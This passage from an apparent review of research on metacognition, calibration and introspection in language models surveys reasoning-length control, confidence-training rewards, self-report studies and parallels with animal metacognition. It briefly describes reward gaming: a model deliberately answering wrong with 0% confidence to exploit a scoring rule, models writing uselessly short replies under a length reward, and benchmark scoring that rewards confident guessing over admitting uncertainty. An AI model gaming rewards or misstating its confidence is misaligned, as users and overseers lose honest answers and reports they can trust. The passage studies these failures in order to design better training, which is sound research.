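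Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained probes on three other reasoning models to predict which tenth of the reasoning a token came from. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 25% on chains longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had left out of the training data. We would expect this drop if the probes relied partly on typical chain lengths, although probes often do worse on unfamiliar data for other reasons.

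The steering result is also inconclusive. Eisenstadt and colleagues steered the model at its last layer, just before it turns its activations into word probabilities. Their vector may therefore make the model more likely to write phrases that usually come near the end, such as "so the answer is", without changing any estimate it uses to decide when to stop.

These findings are compatible with R1's failure to keep to a limit, because relative position is different from a token count, and a model can encode either without using it to follow an instruction. Training can teach a model to follow such instructions. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to keep to a length given in its prompt. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues fine-tuned models to write progress estimates as they reasoned. The best model's estimates were off by an average of 16 percentage points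 on maths problems, which was more accurate than estimates based only on token position and typical length.

Marjanović and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, with an extra reward for finishing within 100 tokens of a target. The model learned to keep to its target, but it solved fewer puzzles than a model trained without the extra reward. When they instead rewarded any length below the target, the model wrote very short, unhelpful responses. In one example of successful training, the model wrote that it had stayed within 300 tokens, but this could be a learned phrase, so the actual lengths are better evidence of control. In both this experiment and L1, the model regulates its length to meet a target that someone else sets.

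### Matching thinking time to difficulty

A model that fully regulated its own reasoning would also choose how long to think. *ShorterBetter* (2025) trains models towards this by sampling several responses to each problem and basing the reward on the length of the shortest correct one. The target length therefore depends on the problem and on what the model can already do, so a problem it can solve in a few lines gets a short target.

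Oh and Gobet describe another method, Rational Metareasoning, which De Sabbata and colleagues introduced in 2024. It gives each chain of reasoning a reward equal to its benefit minus its cost:

reward = log P(right answer with the reasoning) − log P(right answer without it) − γ × number of tokens

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.001, a 500-token chain has a penalty of 0.5. If the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the benefit is 1.39 (using natural logarithms) and the reward is 0.89. If it raises the probability from 90% to 95%, the benefit is only 0.05 and the reward is −0.45. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

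Writing more on hard problems than on easy ones is useful, but it doesn't show that a model is monitoring its reasoning. Training could instead have taught the model to adjust its length to surface cues of difficulty. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can compare several attempts at the same problem. If length depends only on how the problem looks, it should be similar whether an attempt is going well or badly. A model that monitors its work should stop sooner when it has good reason to trust its answer.

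Marjanović and colleagues had R1 attempt each of 30 AIME problems 50 times, which allows a rough version of this comparison. On many problems, accuracy rose with reasoning length up to a point and then fell. They call the most accurate range of lengths the "sweet spot". Two newer models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, showed a similar pattern, although gpt-oss produced much shorter reasoning and did not repeatedly reconsider it as R1 did.

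R1's long attempts may be less accurate because thinking for too long causes errors, as when R1 finds a right answer and then abandons it. Or R1 may keep going when it hasn't found an answer that it accepts, so that the long attempts are the ones that were already going badly. The second explanation would be a sign of self-regulation, and would also mean that cutting those attempts short wouldn't make them right. Researchers could test this by stopping long attempts at several points and checking whether the model had a right answer that it later abandoned.

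On easier problems, R1 generates more reasoning than it needs. It used an average of 1,388 tokens on grade-school maths, and Marjanović and colleagues could cut its output nearly in half with little loss of accuracy by interrupting it and asking for an answer.

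## What do models learn when they are trained to judge themselves?

Training that rewards only right answers gives a model no incentive to stop checking early or to express doubt. Researchers have tried to get models to express doubt by training them to judge their own answers. This usually makes their confidence ratings more accurate, but the ratings can improve without the model getting better at detecting its confident errors.

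### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When wrong answers and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing gives a higher expected score even if the chance of being right is only 1%. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

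They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, giving 1 point for a correct answer and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong one. The model's average score for answering is then above zero only when its probability of being correct is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline, because answering would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average. Barkan and colleagues' contracts, which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, correspond to a threshold of 50%.

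The calculation shows which behavior earns the highest score, but not how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from benchmarks. Benchmarks affect training only through developers who try to do well on them. Reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence because the grade is used as the reward.

### Training on graded answers

The simplest remedy is to show a model many of its own answers, marked right or wrong, and train it to predict the marks. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, did this with Llama 2 and Mistral models, using about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Training on a thousand graded answers was enough to outperform the methods they compared it with, such as asking the model to rate its confidence or sampling several answers. On open-ended questions, the weakest model they trained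 separated right answers from wrong ones better than the best untrained model did when asked for its confidence.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained only a probe on the model's last layer, leaving the model unchanged. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. Open-ended questions required training the model itself, through a small set of added weights called LoRA adapters. So on those questions, the training seems to have done more than read out a judgement already present in a usable form.

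Models trained this way could also learn to predict whether other models' answers were right. This suggests they had learned something closer to grading answers than to monitoring their own thinking, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward the answer and the confidence rating together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer, and then state its confidence q, from 0 to 1. They subtracted the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, from the usual reward:

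reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward simplifies to:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if it states 60%, and 0.20 if it states 100%. A model that states its true chance gets an average reward of p², so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

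The reward for right answers is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, this trick earns 0, while an honest model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average. The trick would still work if the combined reward used the logarithmic score instead, because that score's penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. The same honest model would then earn about −0.07 on average, so it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

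Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs, and tested it on that benchmark and six others. They compared it with the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other benchmarks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
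| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA but left its confidence ratings useless. A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same values as in the table. The figures for the other benchmarks fit this pattern. We would expect this from Kalai and colleagues' argument, since nothing in the ordinary reward favours a lower rating.

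Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. However, the researchers had removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer the question in a third of cases, and both in another third. The model could therefore have learned to lower its confidence when evidence was missing, which anyone could see from the prompt. The six other benchmarks are a better test because they lack this cue. The model discriminated almost as well on them, but its ratings were still off by 21 percentage points on average. It also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question, so its ratings added up to more than 100%.

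The improvement came more from the reward than from writing out an analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the model trained with this reward to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewarding a judgement about the judgement

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim mainly for faithful calibration, so they reward a model for stating confidence that matches the consistency of its outputs. They also ask the model to predict how closely the two match.

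The model writes a response and gives a confidence rating for each sentence. The researchers estimate the output consistency of each sentence and calculate the share of sentences whose rating is close to it. The model predicts this share, and its prediction gets a score:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that receive a higher reward than the average for the same prompt. If a response is more faithful than average, the researchers multiply the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Z is larger when the model has judged the response accurately, so training strengthens those responses more.

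They trained models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on ten datasets. The table shows the average faithfulness score, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Before training | Standard reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning was for Qwen, while Llama gained about 9%. Standard training worked fairly well for Qwen on PopQA itself (0.75), but the improvement didn't carry over to the other datasets, and Qwen scored only 0.20 on one of them. With metacognitive feedback, Qwen scored at least 0.82 on all ten datasets.

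It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from rewarding good self-judgement, because even a bad misjudgement lowers the multiplier only slightly. If the model predicts that 90% of its ratings are faithful but only 50% are, Z is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Most of the change from standard training is therefore that faithful responses count for nearly twice as much. A comparison with a fixed multiplier of 2 would isolate the effect of the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues do report that these predictions improved during training.

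A model can give a faithful rating to a wrong answer, so faithfulness alone isn't enough. The researchers included separate rewards for accuracy and ordinary calibration, partly because a model can improve on faithfulness while getting worse on ordinary calibration, or the reverse.

### From one kind of judgement to another

If training teaches a model to monitor its knowledge in general, practice at one kind of judgement should help with another. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the other, it read two questions and chose the one it thought it was more likely to answer correctly.

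The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question and measured their consistency. For the rating task, they converted consistency into a success rate. For example, if answers that came up nine times out of ten were right 60% of the time, the model learned to state about 60% for such answers. For the comparison task, the model learned to choose the question with the more consistent answers.

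Rating practice helped a lot on new questions from the benchmarks used in training. On grade-school maths, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The table shows the AUROC of its ratings on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
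| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The gains from training on ratings carried over to new subjects, but were smaller there. Training on comparisons didn't improve ratings, and training on ratings didn't reliably improve comparisons. Training on both gave the best ratings for both models. It also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons, but made Llama's slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

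Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two judgements as separate routines. Even so, the model may have only one underlying signal, which training linked to one kind of reply but not the other.

Another of their experiments suggests that this signal is the consistency of the model's answers. When they skipped the conversion and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw consistency, its discrimination was just as good, but its ECE was worse by 0.27 on average. The model's ability to rank its answers therefore didn't depend on the information about accuracy, which only taught it what number to attach to each level of consistency. The right number can differ between subjects. An answer that comes up nine times out of ten may be right 60% of the time on one benchmark and 90% on another. This may be why calibration improved less on new benchmarks and got worse on TruthfulQA, where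 ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) directly studied what such training teaches by training ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. A probe on the last layer produced the prediction, and LoRA adapters let the rest of the model adjust to the task. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers tested the models on topics left out of training.

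The training succeeded by the usual standard, which is correlation with accuracy. The correlation was only 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the probe's predictions afterwards. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain because it also switches from stated confidence to a probe, and because the researchers gave even the chat models plain text without the formatting they were trained on.

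The researchers then compared the predictions with output consistency, which they calculated from the model's probabilities for the options:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

This is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all the options are equally likely. It doesn't depend on which option is right, as three imaginary questions with four options show:

| What the model does | Probability of the right option | Consistency |
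|---|---|---|
| Gives 95% to the right option | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gives 95% to a wrong option | 2% | 0.82 |
| Gives 25% to each option | 25% | 0 |

In the second case, a model that tracks its accuracy should predict a low probability, while one that tracks its consistency will be as confident as in the first.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong answer, and they never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

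Yax and colleagues explain the difference by how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on harder multiplication and on addition and subtraction with numbers of the same size. The medical test used whole specialties that were missing from the training, such as ophthalmology. Testing each model on every dataset supported this explanation. The last column shows the correlation of its predictions with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency:

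| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

The order in which the models learned also fits. Their predictions began to track consistency early in training. With more training on academic subjects or medicine, their predictions matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test questions. The models had apparently memorized which training questions they got wrong.

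Consistency correlates highly with accuracy (0.81), so it is still a useful guide. But it can't distinguish errors a model makes consistently from facts it knows, and consistent errors are common in chat models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled confident errors from such models ten times each and found that 68.4% came back with the same invented name or fact. Much repetition is expected, since the errors were chosen for high confidence. But the study also found that a measure of consistency in meaning distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and only 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. If this holds generally, the signal that carries over best to new subjects may be least useful in the models people actually use.

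Models seem able to detect some of their errors once they have an answer to examine. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma 3 its own trivia answers, it rejected about a third of the wrong ones, and token probability couldn't predict which. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and so may be unable to detect its firmly held errors. This may be too pessimistic, since the models in their study made their predictions before answering and without any reasoning, and so had no answer to examine.

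### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition because the model uses a property of its own internal state. They call accuracy tracking "third-person" because the model learns how accurate it has been on familiar topics, which an outside observer could also learn.

The probe might simply pick up the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer. To test this, the researchers retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network. The predictions got worse, with an average correlation of 0.55, but still tracked consistency on academic subjects and medicine. On arithmetic, they no longer tracked accuracy much better than consistency. So the consistency signal doesn't depend on the final layers, though accuracy tracking seems to.

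This doesn't establish privileged access, because an outsider might also be able to guess from a question how consistent a model's answers will be. Obscure questions, for instance, may produce more varied answers. Only the usual comparison with a second model, especially on new subjects, could rule this out.

### Was the signal already there?

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B, argues that training mainly connects an existing signal to the model's reports and choices. The researchers compared the model's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the answer options, measured in a separate run where it only answered the question. The two matched better than chance even in the pretrained model, more closely after training to follow instructions, and more closely still after fine-tuning on the task.

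The study also used the Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or passes it on. Fine-tuning on this game improved the model's stated confidence, although the training examples contained only the choices "answer" and "delegate", not confidence ratings. After training, the activations from which the model produced its rating contained more information about its uncertainty over the answers. Changing the activations along the relevant directions changed the ratings but mostly left accuracy intact, which is better evidence than a correlation would be that this information affects the ratings.

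Information about how settled the model is on an answer is what carries over to new situations in both studies. Yax and colleagues' models learned to use this information early in training, as we would expect if it was already available. But the Llama study scored confidence against the model's own uncertainty, so a model that is settled on a wrong answer and reports high confidence counts as a success. The study's results therefore can't show that training helps a model notice such errors, and Yax and colleagues' results suggest that on unfamiliar topics it mostly doesn't.

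In the Llama study, training on delegation carried over to confidence ratings, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found no transfer between ratings and comparisons. The tasks may explain the difference. Delegating and rating both require a judgement about one question, so the same signal could drive both replies with little adjustment, but a comparison requires the model to track two such signals and determine which is stronger.

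## Does any of this amount to genuine metacognition?

In Nelson and Narens's framework, the meta level holds a model of the object level. Training can link a language model's ratings and choices to a signal of how settled it is on an answer, but researchers disagree about whether such a signal is a model of anything. They mostly argue about introspection, which roughly corresponds to monitoring, and they set very different standards for it.

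### Four definitions

The most permissive definition is functional. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, count a system as introspecting if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour at the time. For example, a person who notices that she is tempted to start an argument can leave the room or tell someone about the temptation.

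On this definition, a system doesn't have to represent the state as a mental state or learn about it by a special route. It could apply to itself the same principles it uses to interpret others. Kammerer and Frankish chose a broad definition so that assumptions about human minds wouldn't distort the study of animals and AI systems. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that their definition is too general to identify a research programme.

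Some philosophers would also say that only conscious beings have genuine mental states. Kammerer and Frankish reply that we could then ask the same questions about states that function the same way without being conscious. Comșa and Shanahan avoid the issue by using the term "internal states" in their own causal definition.

Song and colleagues add a requirement of privileged access, meaning that a model must provide more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could obtain with no more computation. Their reason is practical. If an outside evaluator does just as well, we gain nothing by asking the model. They note that a model with a shortcut to the value of a single neuron might meet this requirement, and suggest that the definition could exclude such low-level states.

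In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer may be right only because its developers trained it to say so.
- Internality: the state affects the description from inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Gemini's reports of its temperature fail here, because it judged from its own sentence.
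- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state before or while it describes it.

Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion with an example in which researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that is now the most likely word. The sentence is true, but the model recognised nothing before it finished writing. Lindsey therefore asked models whether they noticed an injected thought, because the injected concept can't directly produce the word "yes" and the model needs some further step. He treats the results as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and says that his experiments don't demonstrate it.

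Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model has a state about another of its states, such as "my answer was a guess". Taking activations as input isn't enough, because every layer of a language model does that. A model that classifies a film review as positive computes the result from its own activations, and nobody calls this introspection.

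### Detecting a state without representing it

Singh and colleagues explain the difference with an analogy from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by adding two of them. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values, such as their data types, and act on those descriptions. Language models always use their activations, but second-order computation would require them to represent those activations too.

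A model could report its state accurately without doing this. Suppose that injecting a vector increases the norm of the activations, which is their overall size, and that the model contains a simple rule:

if norm > threshold, write "my activations were altered"

The rule could detect injections reliably. Its reports would depend on the activations, and an outsider who saw only the prompt couldn't predict them. It would therefore provide privileged access and meet Lindsey's first three criteria. But it works like any other feature detector, such as one that makes a model reply in French to a French prompt. Singh and colleagues argue that if an ordinary detector can explain a self-report, we have no reason to call the report introspective.

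They compare this with a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Saying that the strip represents temperature explains little unless some larger system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. How a signal is used also matters on the functional definition. A rule that only prints a sentence controls very little, but if the same signal also led the model to recheck its work, the rule would come much closer to what Kammerer and Frankish describe.

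The simplest version of the rule, that the models just measure the norm, doesn't fit the evidence. In Zou and colleagues' task, random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors didn't work. Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a very large number of features acting together. That detector is more elaborate, but Singh and colleagues' objection also applies to it.

They suggest three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case for second-order computation without proving it:

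- A signal that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality.
- Other parts of the model should use the signal as information about its processing, for example to hedge an answer.
- The signal should follow the abnormality itself rather than a cue that usually accompanies it. Researchers could test a norm detector with an injection that leaves the norm unchanged, or with a high norm and no injection.

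Research on altered activations provides some of the first kind of evidence, because models can also detect random noise. It provides little of the second kind, since Macar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism contributes to other self-reports. Research on confidence provides more of the second kind, because steering stated confidence in Gemma 4 31B changed how often the model declined to answer. However, the signal may represent readiness to commit to an answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

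Singh and colleagues make a different objection to self-prediction, that a model can predict its response without representing that response as its own. Binder and colleagues had themselves suggested that their models succeeded by simulating their own responses. An outsider can't observe that simulation, so the model has privileged access even without such a representation.

People may often do something similar. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain tomorrow, you probably think about the weather rather than inspect your beliefs. Some philosophers think self-knowledge normally works this way. Singh and colleagues acknowledge such accounts and limit their criticism to the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their hidden states. The possibility of self-simulation is therefore a good objection to that claim, but not to every claim that a model introspects.

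### Would people meet the strictest standard?

Human self-knowledge is less direct than it seems. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977) as evidence that people are poor at identifying which of their thoughts and feelings caused them to act. People often give sincere but invented explanations of their own behaviour, much as Claude described the school method of addition after using a different one. Koriat (1997) argued that people use cues such as familiarity to judge how well they have learned something, rather than examining the memory itself.

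In a 2011 book, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the same ability they use to interpret others, which psychologists call mindreading. Carruthers and Williams point out that human metacognition is only weakly accurate, develops late in childhood and varies between cultures, whereas mindreading appears in infancy in every culture. If people had inherited a dedicated self-monitoring ability from distant ancestors, we might expect them to be better at using it.

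A strict enough standard could therefore exclude people, but the findings show different kinds of failure. An invented explanation is inaccurate. A judgement based on familiarity is indirect, but it still relies on a private feeling. Someone who interprets her own mind as she would a stranger's has no special access to her mental states, but she still represents them, so she has second-order thoughts. The human evidence is a good reason not to require direct inspection, but a weaker reason to stop requiring that a system represent its own states.

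*Introspective Machines* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) argues that language models may introspect better than people. People's unreliability at introspection doesn't support this claim by itself, because models also invent explanations of their own processing.

### The same dispute about animals

Psychologists have argued about similar evidence from animals since 1995, when J. David Smith and colleagues had a dolphin classify tones by pitch. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for anything lower. It could also press a third paddle to replace the trial with an easy one, and it did so mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz, which were the hardest to classify.

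Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, notes that the dolphin could simply have learned to avoid tones near 2,100 Hz. He distinguishes private from public mechanisms. A psychologist has to check her memory, which is private, to say whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. But a friend could use public information to predict, about as well as she can, whether she can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. Animals might likewise rely on public information, such as the stimulus or their own hesitation.

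Hampton also describes response competition, in which an animal opts out because every other response is weaker. The same problem affects language models that choose between answering and declining in a single step. Hampton's remedy is to offer the choice before or after the test, as Ackerman and Kumaran did with language models.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, had already used this remedy with monkeys. The monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to find it among others. On some trials, they could decline the test before seeing it and receive a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an arctic fox, summarizes the results: after longer delays, the monkeys were less accurate and declined more tests, but when they were free to decline, they stayed accurate on the tests they took. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*,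 a review, adds that in later experiments, monkeys also tended to decline when the researchers hadn't shown them a picture to remember.

Carruthers proposed a first-order explanation of such results in 2008. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers describes how a monkey could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever image comes to mind. The image represents a picture, not a memory, so the monkey doesn't have to think about its own mind. Carruthers and Williams say that a process can control another, and so be "above" it, without being "about" it. For instance, attention controls perception, but nobody considers attention metacognitive.

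Carruthers and a colleague argue that animals opt out of difficult perceptual tasks because they appraise the risk. The animal expects both answers to fail, finds that prospect unpleasant and chooses the safer option. Capuchin monkeys didn't opt out sensibly in a task with two options, where guessing succeeds half the time, and Carruthers and his colleague suggested that the monkeys might just be less sensitive to risk. Other researchers tested this idea by offering six options, which made guessing much riskier, and the capuchins began to opt out of difficult trials.

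Carruthers disagrees with Smith, Beran and colleagues about whether flexible decision-making has to involve any representation of one's own uncertainty. He accepts their argument in *Animal Metacognition* (2009) that learning which stimuli to avoid is a poor explanation for some of the important results in animals.

Carruthers also predicted that, if opting out is first-order, people who have difficulty representing minds should still opt out sensibly, even if they are worse at judging their own confidence. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, tested this in 2019 with autistic and non-autistic adults. The two groups did equally well on an opt-out task modelled on the animal experiments, but the autistic group was worse at rating their confidence. In both groups, performance on the two tasks was almost unrelated. Carruthers and Williams conclude that animal opt-out tests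 don't measure metacognition, although they acknowledge that people could have two separate kinds.

Language models don't show the same separation. In the four-phase study, stated confidence helped predict whether a model would decline, which makes it harder to dismiss opting out as unrelated to explicit judgements. But both could come from the same first-order signal, so this result doesn't show that either is metacognitive.

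### What recordings from the brain added

Researchers then looked for signs of confidence in the brain. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (2008), Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues trained rats to sort odours and combined recordings of their neurons with computational modelling. Singh and colleagues credit this mix of behavioural and neural evidence with moving the debate over animal metacognition forward.

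The work on rats didn't settle whether they represented their own uncertainty. The review *Metacognition* describes a model in which Kepecs and a colleague equate confidence with the evidence for one choice over another, which is a first-order quantity. Masset, Ott and colleagues set a higher standard in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*. They argue that a confidence signal can support metacognition only if it arises regardless of the source of the information and guides several kinds of behaviour.

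Results from language models are mixed by this standard, because training on delegation carried over to confidence ratings but training on ratings didn't reliably carry over to comparisons.

Researchers still disagree about whether animals have metacognition. Hampton (2019) concludes that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states, while Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue that first-order explanations fit better. Researchers can inspect and alter a language model far more completely than a monkey's brain, so they have a better chance of finding out which mechanism produces a report, but they would still have to agree on which mechanisms count as metacognition.

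### Where the two accounts make different predictions

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out when first-order and second-order confidence should differ. In a first-order model of a choice between left and right, the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence. In their second-order model, confidence comes from separate but related evidence, together with the answer itself. The person judges her own answer much as she would judge someone else's:

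confidence = P(answer is right | confidence evidence, answer given)

Suppose she is right 84% of the time and the errors in the two sets of evidence are independent. If she answers "left", her answer alone makes left 0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25 times as likely as right. If her confidence evidence makes right 20 times as likely as left, the combined odds are 20 / 5.25, or about 3.8 to 1 in favour of right. Her confidence in her own answer is then 21%, so she has detected a probable error. A first-order system can't do this on a two-choice task, because its confidence in the answer it chose never falls below 50%.

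However, Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model can also detect errors, by adding new evidence after the choice. A language model can keep processing a question after answering it, so this could explain why Gemma 3 rejected about a third of its wrong trivia answers. The folded X pattern doesn't distinguish between Fleming and Daw's three models either, because all of them produce it.

Only the second-order model naturally predicts that people will use their own answers as evidence when rating their confidence. When the confidence evidence favours neither side, a first-order system's confidence is 50%. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the second-order system's confidence was about 70%, because the calculation factored in that its answers were usually right. The second-order model also predicts that confidence ratings given after an answer will separate right answers from wrong ones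 better than ratings given before it, and will be lower on average.

An experiment with anagrams supported the prediction about discrimination, but the drop in confidence wasn't statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people judged their own performance more accurately when they had information from their own responses. In the second of these, their confidence also fell. People therefore seem to use second-order computation at least sometimes, so requiring it for genuine metacognition wouldn't exclude them altogether.

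The closest results for language models are mostly the opposite. Gemma 3 12B became overconfident in answers it could see, and Kaddour and colleagues' coding models separated successes from failures slightly better before an attempt than after it. Neither result rules out second-order computation, because a second-order system can also be overconfident if it has mistaken beliefs about its own reliability. In the coding study, moreover, a separate copy of the model judged the work.

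### The results against the standards

*Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), a reply to Kammerer and Frankish, argues that tests of introspection must separate it from response biases and first-order processes. Several tests of language models now control for response biases, but none has ruled out a first-order explanation.

The table compares the main kinds of test with the four definitions. The functional column is marked "yes" only if the model also used the information for something besides a report. The second column combines Lindsey's first three criteria, which apply only to descriptions. His fourth criterion is close to second-order computation, so the last column covers both.

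| Test | Functional | Accurate, grounded and internal | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating confidence | Yes, in Gemma 4 31B | Partly: it depends on internal signals but is often inaccurate | Very little evidence | Not shown |
| Declining or passing on questions | Yes, but inefficiently | Does not apply | Not established | Not shown: first-order confidence could be enough |
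| Binder and colleagues: predicting its own responses | Report only | Partly: for short responses, after training | Yes, for short responses | Not shown: simulation could be enough |
| Plunkett and colleagues: reporting learned preferences | Report only | Partly: grounding is uncertain | No: an outsider could work them out from choices | Not shown: stored facts could be enough |
| Ji-An and colleagues: predicting labels computed from activations | Not shown | Accurate, but grounding not shown | Not shown: the words could be enough | Not shown |
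| Baldelli and colleagues: shifting activations while repeating a sentence | Possibly: small shifts in three of ten models | Does not apply | Possibly | Not shown |
| Detecting altered activations | Report only | Yes for some detections, doubtful for naming the concept | Yes, in some models | Not shown: a detector could be enough |
| Backtracking during reasoning | Possibly: it may be a learned habit | Does not apply | Not shown | Not shown |
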